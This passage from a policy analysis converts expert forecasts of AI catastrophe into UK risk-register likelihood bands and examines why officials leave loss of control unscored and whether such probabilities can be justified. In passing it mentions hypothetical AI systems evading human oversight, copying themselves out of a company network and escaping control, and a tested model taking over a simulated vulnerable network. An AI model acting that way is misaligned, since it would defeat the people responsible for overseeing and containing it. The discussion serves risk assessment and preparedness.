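The bands are wide, so quite different estimates can fall in the same one. Any estimate between about 3% and 14% by 2100 falls in band 2. A forecaster would have to put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 53% or higher to place it in band 4, alongside a pandemic. No expert panel's median comes close to that.

### Why a constant rate may mislead

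A constant rate suits a hazard like a supervolcano, which is about as likely to erupt in one decade as in the next, but the danger from AI depends on which systems exist at the time. Suppose a forecaster believes that nearly all of a 10% risk falls in the five years after AI overtakes human experts. If the forecaster knew when that would happen, the right scores would be band 4 for those five years and band 1 for most of the century. The formula spreads the 10% evenly across the century and gives band 2 throughout.

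The panel's answers for 2030 and 2050 allow a partial check. Under rapid progress, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99 to the end of 2030 and 0.95 to the end of 2050. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.96 for the 20 years between, which works out at about 1% per five years. The same steps for the other answers give these five-year chances:

| Pace of AI progress | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 | Constant rate to 2100 |
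|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.09% | 0.23% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| No assumption | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Rapid | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.54% | 0.70% |

The first column is slightly above the panel's own figures for 2030 because only four and a half years remained until the end of that year. With rapid progress, the near-term risk is higher than the century-long average, which puts it in band 3 instead of band 2. However, 1.1% is so close to the boundary that a slightly lower median would move it back. The medians also come from separate questions, so the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on another.

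### Does a short horizon hide the risk?

One explanation for the gap is that a register with a five-year horizon cannot capture a danger that most people place decades away. The conversion partly supports this, since it reduces the experts' 10% to about 0.7%. The original 10% is therefore not directly comparable with a five-year band.

But a longer horizon would raise every other risk too. A pandemic with a 5–25% chance in each five-year period has a 53–99% chance by 2100. If officials scored everything over the rest of the century, an AI catastrophe would still score well below a pandemic. A short horizon understates a risk relative to others only if that risk is concentrated in later years.

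The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the risk to rise. Their answers imply a five-year chance of AI catastrophe of about 0.006% up to 2030 and 0.18% between 2030 and 2050, a thirtyfold increase. The tournament's AI experts expected a roughly sixfold increase, from 0.2% to 1.2%. The 2026 experts' answers show almost no increase, at least when they assume no particular pace of progress. On their figures, the next five years are about as dangerous as any later five, so the five-year horizon explains very little of AI's absence from the official ratings. It explains more on the superforecasters' older figures, though even 0.006% would fall in band 1 of the British scale, which has no lower limit.

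The two-year period for malicious risks has a larger effect. If officials assessed an AI catastrophe as a threat, as they do terrorism, they would replace the 5 in the formula with a 2. The experts' 5% by 2100 would then become 0.14% and drop from band 2 to band 1. The estimate for rapid progress would stay in band 2, at 0.28%. So treating AI as a threat instead of an accident can change its score by a band even if the experts' estimates stay the same.

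### Neighbours on the matrix

In the 2023 edition, the UK government gave five risks the maximum impact score, which an AI catastrophe would also receive. It put a civil nuclear accident and a release of radiation from a nuclear site abroad in likelihood band 1 (below 0.2%), a larger-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack and a failure of the national electricity transmission system in band 3 (1–5%), and a pandemic in band 4. None of the five was in band 2 or 5.

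In 2026 the UK government raised the impact score for a loss of drinking water to 5, the top score and the same as a pandemic's, after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. A national power outage and an attack with certain unconventional weapons also score 5 for impact, but are rated less likely than a pandemic.

On the 2023 matrix, the panel's main estimate for an AI catastrophe would have gone into the empty cell in band 2, above the two nuclear accidents and below the failure of the power grid. The estimate for slow progress would have gone beside the nuclear accidents. Officials evidently list unlikely risks, so even if they accepted the most sceptical forecasts, low likelihood alone would not be a reason to leave AI out.

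### The Delphi panel's band 4

Saeri and colleagues asked about the five years to September 2030, so their figures need no conversion. The 18 risks that reached at least 10% under business as usual are all in band 4, the same band as a pandemic. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks still exceed 5%, so all would be in band 4, including loss of privacy and toxic content. Putting the results on the British matrix would lose the ranking that the study was designed to produce.

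The estimates at the upper end are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyber attacks, so both extend past 25% into band 5. These intervals reflect only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts.

The Delphi and British impact scales have different thresholds. On the Delphi scale, which MIT FutureTech published in full, the level below catastrophic, "severe", covers up to 1 million deaths. The British maximum score of 5 starts at 1,000 deaths, so many events that the panel would have called severe would score 5 in the UK. On deaths alone, the panel's probability for an event at the British maximum must therefore be higher than its probability for a catastrophe. Financial losses are hard to compare because British officials give a 5 to losses of tens of billions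 of pounds, while the Delphi scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

The panel also considered harm anywhere in the world, while British officials mainly score harm inside the UK. A million deaths spread evenly across the world's population would include more than 8,000 in the UK, and the event would score 5. Losses of $100 billion spread in proportion to economic output would include about $3 billion in the UK, which is a 4 on the British economic scale. The panel was also told to use the highest level reached by any type of harm, so a purely financial loss could count as catastrophic. British officials instead combine several scores into one.

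Here are the main estimates on one scale, with the two versions of the smaller harm event explained below:

| Source | Event | Stated figure | Five-year equivalent | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.01% by 2030 | 0.006% | 1 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Same | 2.13% by 2100 | 0.14% | 1 |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Same | 12% by 2100 | 0.81% | 2 |
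| Sceptics, 2023 adversarial collaboration | AI causes existential catastrophe | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.008% | 1 |
| Concerned participants, same project | Same | 20% by 2100 | 1.4% | 3 |
| Machine-learning authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% in 100 years | 0.26% | 2 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2% by 2100 | 0.14% | 1 |
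| Same experts, no assumption | Same | 5% by 2100 | 0.34% | 2 |
| Same experts, rapid progress | Same | 10% by 2100 | 0.70% | 2 |
| Same experts, rapid progress | Same | 1% by 2030 | 1.1% | 3 |
| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar harm | 10–21.5% for each of 18 risks | 10–21.5% | 4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion, worldwide | 62% by 2050 | about 16% | 4 |
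| Same, adjusted to the UK | Same event reaching the UK | none | about 0.1–2% | 1–3 |
| UK register | AI catastrophe | none | none | none |

Most estimates of a true global catastrophe are in bands 1 and 2, and only the concerned participants and the rapid-progress figure for 2030 reach band 3. The Delphi result is two bands above the panel's main estimate, but the two groups of experts were asked about different events, so little about the government can be inferred from the gap.

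### The smaller harm event

The panel's smaller harm event (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) needs separate treatment because disasters of that size are common by the register's standards. The estimate of about a 16% chance by 2031 assumes that the Forecasting Research Institute's one-in-four figure is conditional on the event happening at all. That is almost certainly correct, because the one-in-four figure and the even chance by 2035 are the lower quartile and median of one set of expected dates.

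The constant-rate formula gives 18% from the panel's 2050 figure alone. This is close to the other result, and both are in band 4. Without the condition, the chance would be 25%, exactly on the border between bands 4 and 5.

The forecasters were asked about an event anywhere in the world, while the UK government lists risks that may directly affect the UK and its interests. The UK has under 1% of the world's people and about 3% of its economic output. The chance of the event happening in the UK would be about 0.1% (band 1) if it struck in proportion to population, and about 0.5% (band 2) if it struck in proportion to output. Neither proportion is quite right, because the forecasters most often expected cyber attacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and these can cross borders, as the 2024 IT outage did. If one such event in ten did serious damage in the UK, the chance would be 1.6% (band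 3).

British officials already give comparable events higher scores than forecasters do. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 register gives a cyber attack on data infrastructure a 5–25% likelihood over two years and a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths. Over five years, that likelihood would be 12–51%. The entry includes attacks that don't involve AI, so it should be higher than a forecast for AI alone, but there is no sign here that officials consider harm of this size less likely than forecasters do.

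### Are the two sides describing different events?

Officials and forecasters could agree about AI and still publish very different documents, because a reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out the extremes that forecasters were asked about. Under earlier instructions released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the departments responsible for risks were to choose a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. The aim was to stop officials comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. A department that followed these instructions for AI would probably choose a large infrastructure failure or cyber attack and discard the death of a tenth of humanity as an unlikely variation.

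Nuclear war is an example of how this rule works in practice. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, and superforecasters put it at 4%. These estimates convert to about 0.5% and 0.3% per five years, both in band 2 and similar to the 2026 panel's figure for AI. The public register has no entry for a nuclear war on that scale, though officials may keep one in the classified assessment. It does include the milder scenario of a nuclear miscalculation between other states. Leaving out extreme scenarios would therefore explain why a register had only a mild AI scenario better than it would explain why it had none.

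The capped impact scale has a different effect, which would appear only if officials scored an AI catastrophe. The Cabinet Office uses non-linear scales so that very different risks fit on one matrix (*Risk assessment methodology*, 2023). But on that matrix, disasters with the top impact score differ only in likelihood.

An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of the UK population, about 7 million people, would have an expected toll of about 24,000 deaths at a five-year chance of 0.34%. A pandemic that killed 200,000 people in the UK, roughly the toll of COVID-19, would have an expected toll of 10,000 to 50,000 deaths at a likelihood of 5–25%. By this measure the two risks are about equally serious. On the matrix, both would score 5 for impact, but the AI catastrophe would look much less serious because its likelihood would be two bands lower.

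This result depends heavily on whose forecast is used. With the superforecasters' figure for 2100, the expected toll from AI is about 10,000 deaths, at the bottom of the range for a pandemic, and with their figure for 2030 it is about 400. Expected deaths are also a poor guide for emergency planners, who can do much more about a pandemic than about a disaster that has destroyed the services they would rely on.

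Using one scale removes most of the apparent conflict between the official and forecast figures. For harms that kill dozens or hundreds of people, officials rate the danger at least as highly as forecasters do. For a global catastrophe, most forecasts convert to five-year chances below 1%, in the same range as dangers that officials already list. There is still no official figure for such a catastrophe. Neither the five-year horizon nor the exclusion of extremes explains why, since the register includes entries with a likelihood below 0.2% and a scored scenario for nuclear conflict. Wide uncertainty about likelihood is not unusual in the register either. According to Infosecurity Magazine, officials published an entry for a major digital outage even though they put its chance anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, a range that covers three of the five likelihood bands.

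## Classification, ownership and politics as explanations

British ministers have told Parliament that the scored register has no entry for an AI catastrophe because AI is a chronic risk and because officials choose the register's scenarios for their usefulness to emergency planners. Outsiders suspect other reasons, such as secrecy, a department's reluctance to publicise its own problem, or a fear of alarming people. Some of these explanations are documented in officials' statements or published procedures. Others are inferences from what officials have published, and a few are conjectures that merely fit the facts. Nearly all the evidence is British.

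### What the chronic label can explain

The documented reason why AI as a whole has no score is that it is labelled a chronic risk. The label began as an editorial decision by the Cabinet Office, which wanted to keep the fast-growing 2023 register usable, and it did not require a judgement about how likely an AI disaster was. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* counts 38 risks in the 2020 matrix and 63 in the 2023 one, while the length rose from 140 pages to 192.

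Climate change and antimicrobial resistance, in which germs stop responding to drugs, show how much the "chronic" label explains. The UK government classes both as chronic and scores neither. However, its *Chronic Risks Analysis* links climate change to severe weather and antimicrobial resistance to outbreaks of disease, and the government scores those events in the register. The table lists them beside the events that officials link to AI, with scores from the government's 2026 matrix.

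| Chronic risk | Sudden event it could worsen | Likelihood | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Heatwave | 1–5% | 4 |
| Climate change | River, coastal or surface water flooding | 1–5% each | 4 |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease | 5–25% | 4 |
| AI | Cyber attack on infrastructure | 5–25% | 3 |
| AI | Larger chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | under 5% | 5 |
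| AI | Loss of control of an AI system | no entry | no entry |

Officials also quantify the slow trend where they can. The 2026 guide includes the Environment Agency's estimate that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, a number that climate change could raise to 8 million by 2050.

A chronic risk can therefore have scored entries for its sudden consequences, so officials could keep AI on the chronic list and still score a loss-of-control incident. But floods and epidemics are far older than the study of climate change or antibiotics, so officials already had entries for events that a worsening trend could contribute to, whereas they would have to write a new entry for loss of control.

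The label makes that step easy to skip, because a minister asked about one particular AI disaster can reply that the government already covers AI. In February 2026, Jarvis gave this kind of reply when asked about loss-of-control scenarios.

Elsewhere the government has treated loss of control as an emergency. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, it commissioned RAND to study how to prepare for and respond to loss-of-control incidents. RAND's European arm published the results in July 2025, the same month as the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The report recommended that governments and AI developers agree on a shared definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting an incident, and that developers set up escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible ways to contain one. This advice concerns a discrete event that needs an emergency response, which is how the government defines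 an acute risk. Classification is the documented reason for leaving AI in general unscored, but it does not explain why loss of control has no entry.

### The technology department's own register

In Britain the department that owns a risk, known as the lead department, also plans the response to it. Angela Eagle, who became security minister in mid-2026, told MPs that the classified National Security Risk Assessment makes lead departments accountable "across all risks" (Westminster Brief, *National Resilience Planning*, 2026). The natural lead department for AI is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which keeps its own AI risk register.

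Jarvis told Parliament that this register covers the full range of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, including loss of control. Ministers have not published it or said whether its scenarios have likelihood scores, or whether any reaches the scale of a global catastrophe. The department also set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023, which the House of Lords Library describes as coordinating work with the AI Security Institute to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. The people doing this work presumably have some view, perhaps a rough one, of how likely those risks are.

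Documents show that the department has loss-of-control scenarios and that the national register does not. No published document explains why the scenarios are not in the register. The department may never have proposed adding one, the Cabinet Office may have rejected one, or one may already be in the classified assessment.

One obstacle may be that departments do not agree on what they would be scoring. In February 2026 an MP asked how the technology department defines loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied in March that many experts take the possibility seriously and described government-funded research, but he gave no definition. Without an agreed definition, officials could not easily move a scenario from one register to another, let alone estimate its probability. This explanation is inferred from a short written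 answer, and such answers often leave out things that ministers know.

Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, defended the system of lead departments to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He argued that departments hold the legal powers, and that a country that ran every crisis from one place could deal with only one at a time. Eagle also defended the system a week later, telling the committee that the people who know a sector best should be the ones thinking about its emergencies.

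Other witnesses at McGuinness's session described how the system can fail. Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister, said the centre of government should not let departments "mark their own homework", and that once one department owns a risk, others sometimes stop worrying about how it might spread to them. This matters for AI because a serious loss of control could disrupt hospitals, banks and power supplies, none of which the technology department runs. Pauline Neville-Jones, a former security minister, recalled that MI5 once warned a prime minister of a likely rise in terrorism and nothing happened, partly because the government had no easy machinery for dealing with it.

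Neville-Jones also questioned whether a department with a large role in promoting technology should oversee the government's cyber security. A critic could extend her doubt to AI and suspect that the department is reluctant to publicise the worst harm that the industry it promotes might cause. This is conjecture, and she did not claim it. There is also some evidence against it, since the department included loss of control in its register and houses the institute that studies the problem.

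### What the public cannot see

The full risk assessment is classified, so officials know more than they publish, and their private ratings may be closer to the forecasters' estimates than their published ones are.

Officials sometimes name a danger without publishing an analysis of it. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, but adds only a note that the analysis is under review. At other times officials release an assessment reluctantly. The MP Adrian Ramsay said in June 2026 that the government had released a national security assessment by the Joint Intelligence Committee, its senior body for judging intelligence, only after a freedom of information request and in redacted form, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

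But officials do publish some specialist assessments. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) is a public companion to the national register. It covers infectious diseases, environmental hazards and other acute health emergencies over five years. It is more detailed than the register and uses the same kind of reasonable worst-case scenario. The technology department could in principle publish an AI equivalent.

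The government might have security reasons for not publishing a likelihood band. Michael Brunton-Spall, a cyber security official in the department, told the National Resilience Committee in April 2026 that the government does not publish details of cyber attacks on its systems, because adversaries would learn which attacks it had detected. The same reasoning would justify withholding test results that showed which AI models could help someone build a weapon. It is a much weaker reason for withholding a likelihood band, because the register already includes scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and a band as wide as 1–5% would be of little use to an attacker.

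Even if the department has privately scored its scenarios, its figures could be lower than the forecasters'. They could also be for an event far smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, such as an AI system copying itself out of a company's network and taking a week to shut down. Officials' private attention to loss of control is documented, but it is conjecture that they have privately estimated the chance of a catastrophe.

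### Political caution

Many observers suspect that governments play down AI catastrophe because they want the industry's investment. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The official reason, quoted by the House of Lords Library, was to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". That month Britain also declined to sign the communiqué of an AI summit in Paris. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by January 2026.

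None of this is good evidence about how likely officials think a catastrophe is. The Paris text was mostly about inclusivity and sustainability, so a government could refuse to sign it and still worry a great deal about loss of control. A slow legislative programme suggests reluctance to regulate, which is compatible with almost any estimate of the danger. The institute also kept working on loss of control after it was renamed. One of its teams designs ways to stop AI systems undermining human control, and another funds research into making systems behave as people intend.

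American policy changed more sharply. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety and told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Much of the policy debate there now centers on competition. In a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) describes national competition in AI as five races: to develop the most advanced systems, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global market, to gain military power, and to avoid a large-scale disaster caused by neglecting safety. He argues that countries that manage AI accidents well could overtake the early leaders. So a government that sees AI mainly as a race can still have a strong reason to care about its risks, though the American intelligence agencies wrote little about them in their 2026 assessment.

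The clearest statement of caution by a senior official comes from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5. In his annual threat update of October 2025, which the House of Lords Library quotes, he raised the possibility that autonomous AI systems might one day "evade human oversight and control". He then said that he would choose his words carefully, given the risk of "hype and scaremongering", and that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. An official who thinks this way might well hesitate to publish a percentage. But McCallum brought the subject up himself, and added that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

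Officials have been wary of alarming people about emergencies in general. McGuinness summed up the reticence in government as "We must not spook the public", and de Minckwitz recalled intense internal battles over publicity for the national alert system. Eagle told the same committee that "we do not want to frighten people" when she explained a planned campaign to help households prepare for emergencies. None of them was talking about AI catastrophe. The government has evidently overcome some of this reticence, since it publishes a scenario in which a pandemic makes half the population ill. Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office's director of civil contingencies, told the committee that since Covid the official doctrine has been to give the public more information, because people use it more intelligently than officials had assumed.

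The order of events is a more serious problem for the political explanation. The government left AI unscored in August 2023, while it was preparing to host a summit on AI safety and three months before it launched the institute under its original name. RAND's 2024 assessment for the American government, published before the change of administration, also gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. The later policy changes cannot have caused these omissions, though political caution may be one reason there is still no number.

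The practice did not change when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government either. Tech Monitor reported that when the 2023 register came out, the Labour MP Darren Jones, then in opposition, complained that it "barely mentioned" AI and called for a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the risk. Three years later, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister presented the 2026 edition to Parliament, according to Defence Online. ThreatCluster's *UK Government Adds AI Cyber and Election Risks to National Risk Register* (2026) names the Chief Secretary as Darren Jones. The new edition still treated AI as a chronic risk. This suggests that the method, which Labour inherited, matters more than the minister's views, though such demands are also easier to make in opposition.

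### Officials who speak openly

Officials often mention the risk of AI catastrophe, which they probably would not do if they were avoiding the subject for political reasons. At the 2023 summit Britain signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of substantial risks from "unintended issues of control". The AI Security Institute has written that a worst case could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". A peer quoted that passage in the House of Lords in January 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security". The Government Office for Science went further with the finding on potentially existential harms in its June 2026 scenarios.

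Like the register, these statements include no probability. Narayan also tends to attribute the concern to others. In December 2025 and March 2026 he said that many experts take loss of control seriously, which leaves open how seriously the government takes it. When an MP asked whether the modelling of risks from the most advanced AI was adequate, he described the institute's work and its contribution to growth but did not say whether the modelling was adequate. Political caution could therefore affect the numbers even though it does not prevent discussion of the subject. For AI catastrophe this is conjecture, since no document or witness confirms it.

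A less political explanation is that officials may sincerely regard AI as something that speeds up familiar dangers, and so assess it through their entries for those dangers. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published with the latest register, describes AI as a source of great opportunities and of overlapping risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, with cyber attacks and deepfakes as examples. Brunton-Spall described AI-assisted hacking similarly. The institute had just tested Anthropic's Mythos model, which took control of a simulated and deliberately vulnerable network without human help, but he said it did not seem to find new openings in well-secured ones. He called this a change in the pace of attacks, "not a sudden change" in capability.

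### Planning for common consequences

The best defence of present practice is that most emergency plans do not depend on the cause, so the British government prepares for what it calls common consequences. It keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for use in any emergency. A hospital that has lost its electricity needs generators and fuel whether the cause was a storm, a saboteur or an AI system. On this view, adding an AI entry to the register would not add to the country's preparations.

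McGuinness made a related argument from his work with businesses. He said that when an adviser describes a specific threat, managers ask whether it is likely, decide that it probably will not happen to them, and do nothing. If the adviser instead tells them that they must keep their service running whatever happens, they start to think about resilience. He also doubted that seeing classified information would make companies safe. Many readers would dismiss the threat of an AI catastrophe, so an entry on it might even reduce the register's credibility with them. Neville-Jones disagreed with McGuinness's general argument, saying that people need a reason before they will act.

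The planning defence is also well documented. Jarvis gave it to Parliament, and the 2026 guide sets it out at length. Jackson's paper gives it some support. He thinks that AI accidents may become a normal feature of complex systems, costing from millions to billions of dollars, and that most would fall well short of a national catastrophe. Resilience to these smaller accidents would be useful whether or not the extreme scenarios happened.

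Critics reply that loss of control does have a usable response plan. RAND's European arm made recommendations to the government that mostly cover the first hours or days of an incident, including who detects it, whom a company must tell, and how to contain the system. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, has proposed that countries agree on ways to switch off AI systems that have escaped control, and that cloud companies be liable for such systems running on their machines. A plan for common consequences, with measures such as stockpiles and hospital generators, does nothing to stop a system that is still spreading. An entry in the register would give somebody the job of planning for that earlier stage.

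Australian researchers have tried to show that such an entry is feasible. The Strategist reports that 64 experts in AI and governance applied the British method to five threats, including loss of control and people gaining access to dangerous capabilities through AI. The experts estimated the chance over five years that each would cause more than nine deaths or $20 million in costs. They gave 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities, and thought the harm would probably be 201–1,000 deaths or $2–20 billion a year. They gave loss of control a 10–20% chance of causing harm above the same low threshold. Depending on the threat, 78–93% of the experts rated existing government measures inadequate.

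The exercise differs from the British method in a way that makes the results look worse. British officials estimate the chance of one fully specified scenario. The Australian experts estimated the chance of passing a low threshold and then, separately, how bad the harm might be. If analysts plot the two answers as one point on a matrix, they give a severe event the likelihood of a mild one. The article is more persuasive on ownership. Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and aircraft, but none for general-purpose AI. Britain is better placed because it has a department, an institute and an internal register, but local planners cannot see what is in the register.

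The critics' case is stronger for an incident that people could still contain. The defence is stronger for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, because a local resilience forum could do little about it, and RAND's American researchers could suggest no response either. Governments still plan for disasters they hope never to see. British officials are rewriting the country's war books, the operational plans for a major conflict. Eagle told the committee that this does not mean ministers expect a war "any minute", only that they do not want to improvise a response. Officials could also have a classified plan for an AI catastrophe without a public entry, and nobody outside government would be able to tell.

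## Whether the evidence allows a probability

Officials might also leave an AI catastrophe unscored because they think nobody can justify a number. Evidential conservatism is the view that analysts should state a probability only when past events or a tested model support it, and should otherwise describe the danger in words. People who hold this view may still consider the danger grave. British ministers have not given this reason, and their officials publish poorly supported scores for other risks. RAND's researchers did use the argument in their assessment for the American government.

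### RAND's case against a number

Willis and colleagues explain that the evidence is too sparse to support a probability for several of their six hazards. AI is new, so it has no historical record. Supervolcanoes have erupted, but rarely and long ago. Rapid and extreme climate change would result from processes that scientists understand poorly.

When data are scarce, analysts often use structured elicitation, a set procedure for getting probabilities from specialists. The Delphi study and the forecasting tournaments both use it. Willis and colleagues think elicitation would probably be inadequate for a very new or poorly understood risk. For the foreseeable future, they would have low confidence in any estimate of such a risk, whatever its source.

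They also think the hazards are too different for one figure to compare them fairly. Asteroids follow natural laws, while the danger from AI comes from people pursuing a useful technology, and the evidence about each is quite different. Making probability the main basis of comparison, they write, "would submerge more information than it would reveal". For each hazard, they instead ask how it could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. This shows which links in a chain of events researchers understand, and planners can test a policy against the chain without knowing how likely it is. The British government's 2026 AI scenarios work in much the same way.

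The point about comparison is a good reason not to rank hazards by probability alone. It is a weaker reason to leave probabilities out, because an analyst can print a figure next to a note on its quality, as RAND's summary table does for asteroids and supervolcanoes. Low confidence does not rule out giving a figure either. Willis and colleagues warn in a footnote that low confidence does not mean low probability, only that the current understanding could easily change. When British officials have low confidence, they publish a score with long uncertainty lines. RAND's researchers could have done the same for AI but chose to give no figure.

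### Past events, theory and judgement

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than RAND. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that governments should not rely on these forecasts at all. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies. But they say a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and a percentage alone is not enough. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, the public would ask for the evidence before preparing.

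One way to justify a probability is to count past events. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by about 20%. For AI, proposed reference classes include the extinction of other species, past upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps answer the main questions, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. The 2023 adversarial collaboration supports their argument, since its two camps started from different historical comparisons, which probably had a large influence on their answers.

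Forecasters can also work from a tested theory, as they do for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as size increases, so they can estimate the frequency of larger ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, show how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this works only because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The unknowns for AI are technical progress and how people govern it. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and it doesn't help estimate the probability of loss of control.

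The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found little more than speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge or models that made their hunches more credible than other people's.

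Defenders of these forecasts usually accept that they are judgements but deny that this makes them worthless. In his post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities for events that cannot repeat, including the destruction of humanity by AI this century. He argues that a probability does not have to describe how much its author knows. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can put the chance of heads at 50%, and someone who has never heard of either team in a football match can give each a 50% chance of winning. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how risk analysts in other fields use expert judgement where data are missing. They treat an expert's number as a degree of belief and revise it in light of new evidence, such as test results, though the paper warns that experts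 may overrate a widely discussed danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander on the principle. They object that these particular forecasts are unreliable and that nobody has justified them. They think this could change in theory but do not expect it to.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons not to trust a probability that a forecaster cannot explain just because the forecaster has been right before. First, being good at predicting elections does not show that someone can predict alien landings, and AI catastrophe is about as far from the questions on which forecasters have proved themselves. Second, the usual scoring methods barely penalise people who exaggerate rare dangers.

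Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the scoring problem with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so exaggerates the probability of anything rarer. They calculate that if the two answered different sets of questions, it would take about a hundred million questions to show that the second forecaster was worse under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Both scores are standard measures of forecast accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable".

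That claim is too strong. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect their scores almost equally. The logarithmic score would very probably distinguish the forecasters after roughly 100,000 questions, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Gross exaggeration would be detectable sooner. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and those figures were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened. A tournament with many questions about rare events could therefore identify people who habitually exaggerate, but it could not show that skill at judging rare events carries over to AI. The objection about elections and aliens is therefore the more serious of the two.

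Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so people who are unsure have reason to report something near the top of their range. But this is not necessarily a distortion, because someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should act as if it were about 0.5%, the average of the two. Reporting that average also gives them the best expected score.

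Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately discuss only reasons why forecasts might be too high, on the grounds that campaigners who use high estimates to argue for restrictions carry the burden of proof. One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident of their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked that policies also help if the risk is high.

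### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting the evidence and the ignorance separately, as an alternative to giving a bare percentage or no estimate at all. Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, takes his method from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that dates from the 1970s. He argues that probability suits randomness, such as the roll of a die, much better than it suits ignorance, which is the main difficulty with AI.

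Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence gives a star a minimum support of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The evidence rules out only the two blank faces, so as many as four of the six could have a star, and he calls this 4/6 Plausibility. A person who has to name a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much the person does not know. Once all six faces are visible, Belief, Plausibility and probability are equal.

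Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and probability is C ÷ (C + N), which ignores ignorance altogether. These are his examples, with descriptions added:

| Who holds the view | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
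| Person with the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Fully informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
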